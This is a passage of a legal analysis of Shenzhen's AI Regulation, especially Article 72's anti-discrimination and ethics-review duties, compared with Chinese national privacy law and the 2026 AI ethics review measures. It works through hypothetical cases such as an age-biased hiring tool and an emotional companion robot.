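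### An older job applicant

An employer might buy software that gives lower scores to job applicants over 45. Age is not on Article 72's list of grounds, but the 等 in the Chinese text leaves room for it, and age, like sex or ethnicity, is a trait people cannot change. However, the legislature could easily have named such a common ground and did not. An applicant over 45 would have a reasonable argument under the Chinese text and almost none under CSET's translation.

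The applicant must also be a "user", a term the Regulation does not define. Someone who creates an account on a recruitment app and uploads a CV is a user of that app in the ordinary sense. Someone who emails a CV to an employer, whose staff then feed it into the software, never uses the software themselves. On a literal reading, the employer is the only user in the second case, so the ban protects only the first applicant. A court could read the word more broadly to cover everyone assessed by the software, but Article 72 does not require this.

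The Personal Information Protection Law avoids both problems. Article 24 protects "individuals", whether or not they use the product, and requires fair results without listing grounds of discrimination. If the score greatly affects the applicant's rights, they can ask the employer to explain it and can refuse a purely automated decision. Under Article 55, the employer must also assess the effect on individuals before using such a system.

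The Regulation may still help an applicant against the software's developer. Most duties in the privacy law fall on whoever decides how and why to use the personal information, which is usually the employer. Article 72 applies to AI research as well as use, so it could reach a developer who never handles the job applications. This argument works only if age counts as a ground of discrimination and the applicant counts as a user.

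### Customer records for a model developer

Suppose a Shenzhen retailer wants to give two million purchase records to a company that will use them to train its own AI model. The retailer replaces names and phone numbers with codes and keeps the key. If the retailer uses AI in its business, Article 33 probably applies, and this step meets its requirement. If the retailer doesn't use AI, the data regulation imposes the same duty.

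Neither step is enough to comply with national law. The records are still personal information, so Article 23 of the privacy law requires the retailer to obtain its customers' separate consent and to tell them the developer's name and contact details, the purpose and method of use, and the kinds of data involved. Article 55 requires an impact assessment before the transfer. A retailer that relied on the word "anonymize" in Article 33 and skipped these requirements would risk a fine under Article 66.

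The retailer could instead hire the developer to process the records on its behalf. Article 21 would then require a contract and supervision rather than the separate consent in Article 23. But the developer could use the data only for the purposes in the contract, which would not normally include training a model to sell to other retailers.

Consent also weakens the local duty. If customers agree to the transfer, Article 27 of the data regulation no longer requires de-identification, and the retailer could argue that Article 33 doesn't either. It would still have to respect the terms of the consent, including any promise to remove names.

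The Regulation adds almost nothing in this case. It does not specify a method of de-identification, although a national guide already existed. China Justice Observer's *Information Security Technology — Guide for De-identifying Personal Information* (2019) lists the guide as in force since March 2020, with Tsinghua University and an Alibaba company among its main drafters.

### No known case under Article 72

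General searches found no court case or penalty that cites Article 72, but they did not cover databases of judgments or penalty decisions, so one may exist. An authority also has little need to cite the article, because another law sets the amount of any fine.

In July 2026 the national market regulator ordered Trip.com Group, which runs the Ctrip travel platform, to pay 5.179 billion yuan in fines and forfeited gains. The regulator acted under national anti-monopoly law because the company had forced some hotels into exclusive agreements and lowest-price terms, according to Xinhua's *Antitrust penalty on travel giant underscores China's push for healthier platform economy* (2026). The case therefore did not test Shenzhen's ban. Three days later, Shanghai's consumer council called on the company to stop charging loyal customers higher prices, according to the commentator 听风译码's *携程认了51亿罚单，但杀熟的算法还在替你定价*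 (2026).

The same commentary argues that customers struggle to prove such discrimination because companies treat their algorithms as trade secrets. In its opening example, a traveller saw a hotel room in Japan for 7,000 yuan on Ctrip and paid 4,000 at the front desk, but Ctrip could have charged every customer the same mark-up. To show price discrimination, the traveller would need another customer's quote for the same room at the same time, and probably the platform's records of how it set both prices. Article 72 gives customers no right to see those records, though the 2026 pricing rules require platforms to preserve them and cooperate with the market regulator.

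## How Shenzhen's ethics review duty relates to national ethics review

The Regulation's ethics review duty, in the first paragraph of Article 72, requires anyone engaged in AI research or use to review their AI products and services against the ethical and security norms. They must also assess possible harm to national interests, public safety, commercial order and personal rights.

The Chinese text treats these as two tasks, a review against the norms (伦理安全规范审查) and a risk assessment (风险评估). The first is difficult because the city has published no norms. A company can do the second by choosing its own method. Article 72 does not specify who carries out either task, whether they must finish before launch, or whether the company must keep a record. A product manager could do both in an afternoon and write nothing down. The company would then struggle to prove to an official that the review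 had taken place, and the official would have little basis for showing that it was inadequate.

National rules now supply most of the missing procedure, although they apply to a somewhat different set of activities.

### From the 2022 Opinions to the 2026 measures

In 2022 the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics. This policy document covers all fields of research and, according to Geopolitechs, set the overall design for later rules.

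The 2023 Ethics Measures turned that design into a procedure in which each institution reviews its own projects and outside experts re-examine the riskiest ones. The list of projects for re-examination already included three kinds of AI: systems that can mobilise public opinion, highly autonomous decision-making systems and systems that closely integrate people with machines.

The industry ministry consulted on rules specifically for AI from 7 August to 22 September 2025. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates their adoption to 20 March 2026, and they took effect on 3 April, the day of their release. According to the introduction to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, the draft already required organisations that create AI systems to set up an ethics committee or outsource the review.

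*Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026) quotes Wei Yiming, an expert on industry and information technology, as saying that the 2026 measures adapt the general review procedure to AI and fill gaps in it. Most of the measures' review provisions use "shall", and Article 32 provides for penalties under other laws, including those on cybersecurity and data security, so the measures are less optional than Yao's word "guideline" suggests. They refer to the 2023 measures for committee membership, re-examination and registration, so a company needs both texts.

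### Which projects need which review?

The 2026 measures apply to AI research, technological development and "other activities" that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Article 72 covers every AI product and service, including those a company only uses, whether or not they pose such risks.

A Shenzhen shop that buys a ready-made chatbot to answer customers would have to carry out the local review. It would probably not need the national one, because buying and using a chatbot is neither research nor development, though the phrase "other activities" leaves some doubt. The national measures would apply to a university project that trains an experimental model and ends in a journal article if the work carried ethical risks, but the project might have no product or service to review under Article 72.

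Many companies developing AI in Shenzhen will need both reviews. Neither text allows one review to replace the other, but a careful national review would probably cover most of what Article 72 requires. It would mainly omit commercial order, which is not among the national criteria. A company whose pricing software could help it drive out competitors would also need to assess that risk.

### The 2026 procedure step by step

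In Geopolitechs' unofficial translation, an ordinary review works as follows:

1. The project leader applies to the organisation's own ethics committee. If there is no committee, or it cannot do the work, the organisation entrusts the review to a service centre, an outside body that carries out ethics reviews for others. The application includes the algorithms, data sources, testing methods and expected users, as well as a risk assessment, an emergency plan and a signed commitment to follow ethical rules.
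2. The committee or centre decides whether to accept the application and which procedure to use. Two members can handle a simplified review if the risks are no greater than those of daily life, or if the project only makes minor changes to an approved plan. Disagreement between them sends the case to the full procedure.
3. In the full procedure, at least five committee members attend the meeting. They must include people from different professional backgrounds, such as AI, ethics and law. Outside experts can advise but not vote.
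4. The members examine six matters: human well-being, fairness, controllability and trustworthiness, transparency and explainability, accountability, and privacy.
5. Within 30 days of accepting the application, the committee or centre approves the project, approves it with changes or rejects it. It can extend the deadline in complex cases. An applicant has three working days to appeal.
6. After approval, the committee or centre reviews the project again, generally at least once every 12 months, and can suspend or end it if the risks have changed.

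The six criteria have broad headings but cover specific questions. Under controllability, for example, members ask whether a system can cope with extreme situations and whether users can intervene in its operation. Under accountability, they check whether logs record enough about the data and models at each stage to trace what happened.

For projects on the re-examination list, the organisation must also apply for expert re-examination after the first review. A group of experts checks whether the initial opinion was lawful and reasonable. The authorities have 30 days to return the experts' opinion, and the committee or centre then makes the final decision based on it. Follow-up reviews take place at least every six months.

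Article 26 may exempt a project from expert re-examination if the project already needs registration, filing or approval under other rules, such as those on generative AI, and that process covers ethical requirements. The project must still undergo the first review. Geopolitechs claims in its introduction that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file their algorithms, but the translated measures contain no such requirement.

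Geopolitechs compares the system to an administrative approval process, which is a fair description of the paperwork. For projects outside the re-examination list, however, the decision is usually made by a committee that the developer appoints and pays. Article 9 requires the developer to ensure the committee's independence, but members may find it hard to reject a product their employer has already spent a lot on, and the same committee hears any appeal.

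### Four bodies with similar names

In November 2024, the general office of Shenzhen's city government issued *深圳市关于加强科技伦理治理的实施方案* (2024), a science and technology ethics plan to carry out the 2022 Opinions, the 2023 Ethics Measures and a Guangdong provincial plan. It creates a coordination mechanism between city departments, with an office in the science and technology bureau, and an expert committee to advise on major decisions. The expert committee is separate from the municipal AI ethics committee and advises on all fields of science.

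| Body | Legal or policy basis | Who sets it up | Role in an individual AI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Municipal AI ethics committee | Article 65 of the Regulation | Shenzhen government | No approval power; can assess whether a company follows the norms |
| In-house ethics committee | 2023 and 2026 measures | Company, university or hospital | Approves, changes or rejects the project, then follows it up |
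| Service centre | 2026 measures | Provincial or national authorities, through an existing organisation | Reviews or re-examines projects on commission, but cannot do both for the same project |
| Coordination mechanism and its expert committee | Shenzhen's 2024 plan | Shenzhen government | Settles major ethical questions with expert advice; no routine approvals |

The plan, in a copy reposted by Northwest A&F University's Shenzhen institute, mentions neither the municipal AI ethics committee nor the Regulation that requires it. The copy is missing a few headings, but its task list is detailed enough that it would probably mention an active AI committee. Instead, the plan assigns the lead on AI research to the science and technology bureau and the lead on AI-related industries to the industry bureau.

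The city plan therefore gives other bodies much of the work that Article 65 assigns to the committee. Six named departments, along with other regulators, are to develop ethics standards for AI and other key fields. Each department must supervise ethics in its own industry, explore a risk-based review system, and inspect organisations on site where necessary. The plan cannot repeal a duty in the Regulation, but it may have made setting up the missing committee seem less urgent to officials.

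The plan also has stronger enforcement measures than Article 65. Leaders of city-funded AI research projects must sign an ethics commitment before the project starts. Applicants who have violated ethical requirements are ineligible for city research funding and awards. The authorities can stop a project, recover its funding or temporarily bar those responsible from publicly funded research. Most of these sanctions matter little to a company that takes no public money, but many of Shenzhen's AI companies seek subsidies.

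### Where would the municipal committee fit?

The municipal committee must follow national rules, and the 2026 measures are now the most relevant of these, but they give the committee no automatic role. Article 33 of the measures defines "local" authorities as departments designated by provincial governments, so a private Shenzhen company with a project on the re-examination list must apply to a Guangdong provincial department rather than to the city. Companies owned by the central government apply to national departments.

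Guangdong could still involve the committee. Article 34 of the measures allows provincial authorities to write detailed rules, and Guangdong could use these to ask city committees, for example, to collect reports of new risks. The province could also build a service centre around the committee, but the committee would be poorly suited to this role. A service centre needs full-time staff and reviews projects for the organisations that commission it, while Article 65 makes the municipal committee responsible for supervising AI companies.

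The regional ethics platform in the 2024 plan is a better candidate for a service centre. The city was to build it by 2025, based on suitable organisations such as the Shenzhen biomedical ethics review committee, which already has experience of ethics review. The platform would review projects, monitor risks and advise organisations in fields including AI, which is close to the work of a service centre. The province or a national department would still have to establish or recognise it as a centre under the 2026 measures.

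### The 2026 pilot and Guangdong's draft law

The industry ministry began testing the national system soon after issuing the measures. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported that the pilot would start in provinces with national pilot zones for AI innovation and application. The pilot ran from 1 June to 30 November 2026. MLex's *China to start pilot AI-ethics review across key industries in June* (2026) reported that it required companies and research institutions in key industries to review their AI activities.

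Each province was to nominate one or two cities. *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists the expected results, including more than five standards, a database of ethics risk cases and at least three expert re-examinations organised by provincial authorities. Three is few for a large province, but the cases could help clarify the broad categories on the re-examination list. The pilot also called for coordination between city departments, which Shenzhen's 2024 plan had already provided for.

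Guangdong appears to qualify because its capital, Guangzhou, is building one of the national zones, according to *广州拟立法促进人工智能发展* (2026), from the business news outlet Yicai. It is not known whether Shenzhen took part. Jiang's *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (2026) reported in late August that the ministry was organising reviews in several cities, but did not name the cities. Searches found no official list of participants or account of what Guangdong or Shenzhen did under the pilot.

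A provincial law could clarify Shenzhen's role. Guangdong was seeking public comments on a draft AI regulation in September 2026, as Chen reported in *构建人工智能发展制度框架 广东这份法规等你提意见* (2026). Searches found no account of the draft's ethics provisions and no notice of its adoption. The draft is separate from Guangzhou's AI regulation, which was due for a third reading and a vote in October.

### An emotional companion robot

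Suppose a Shenzhen company with 60 employees is developing a robot for older people who live alone. The robot remembers conversations, recognises sadness in its owner's voice and suggests calling a relative. Article 42 of the Regulation supports AI products that protect the interests of older people, which includes this robot.

Under Article 72, the company must review the robot and assess its risks. The risks to personal rights are the most obvious, because the robot records private conversations and a lonely owner may come to depend on it. A fall or a hacked camera could raise safety concerns. The robot could also affect commercial order by urging its owner to renew a paid subscription. The company would have to decide for itself how serious each risk is, and Article 72 does not require it to send the results to anyone.

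The company could borrow its norms from national guidance. In May 2026 a national cybersecurity standards committee issued general guidelines on the ethics and safety of AI applications, which World Internet Conference (2026) describes as a reference document based on principles. A guideline on robot research and development, which the science ministry released on 30 November, is more useful. Wen's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (2026) reports that it requires companion robots to be assessed for emotional attachment and for how hard it would be for users to leave. Developers must provide a way to end the relationship, and they must not optimise a robot for longer use or stronger attachment. If the company had planned to train its robot to maximise daily conversation time, it would have to choose another target.

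The company must also follow the 2026 measures, since the robot could affect its owner's dignity and health. It has only 60 employees, so it might use a service centre rather than set up its own committee. The reviewers would probably ask whether the owner can switch off the memory function, where the recordings go, and what the robot does if its owner talks about suicide.

It is less clear whether the robot is on the re-examination list. The first item covers "human–machine integration systems" with a significant impact on behaviour, emotions, life and health. The robot is designed to affect emotions, but "integration" could refer only to technology that connects closely with the body, such as a brain implant. On a broader reading, it could include a machine that someone lives with for years. The broader reading has some support from Xinhua's report on the pilot, which described emotional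 dependence as a growing ethical risk. The company would be wise to ask the provincial department before assuming that one review is enough.

If the robot is on the list, the company might still qualify for the exemption. A robot that holds conversations may need a generative AI filing. In November 2026 the robot maker 自变量机器人 (X Square Robot) completed such a filing in Guangdong for its GreatWall model, according to *大湾区首家通用具身智能大模型完成备案* (2026), a report on the provincial news site Southcn. But a filing counts under Article 26 only if it covers ethical requirements, and a check of the model's output might not cover whether the finished robot makes its owner dependent.

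National rules on human-like AI are more relevant. The December 2025 draft, as described in Insurance Journal's *China Issues Draft Rules to Govern Use of Human-Like AI Systems* (2025), required providers to have ethics review systems and to remind users that they were dealing with AI, including when users showed signs of overdependence. The final rules took effect in July 2026, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). Even if the final rules kept the ethics review requirement, it would probably not exempt the robot from re-examination, because a duty to maintain a review system is not a filing or an approval.

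Without an exemption, the two stages could take about 60 days, plus time to prepare documents and make changes. No step would involve the municipal AI ethics committee. The city might see the results if the company applied for a subsidy, because the industry bureau's funding rules require ethics documents for sensitive projects.

The answer could change if the company later updated the robot to decide by itself when to call an ambulance. The robot would then come closer to another item on the list, highly autonomous decision-making where there are risks to safety or health. Liu's *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线* (2026) explains that the science ministry's guideline also calls for a new risk assessment after a major increase in autonomy, and for another ethics review if necessary. Article 72 does not specify whether an update requires a new review.
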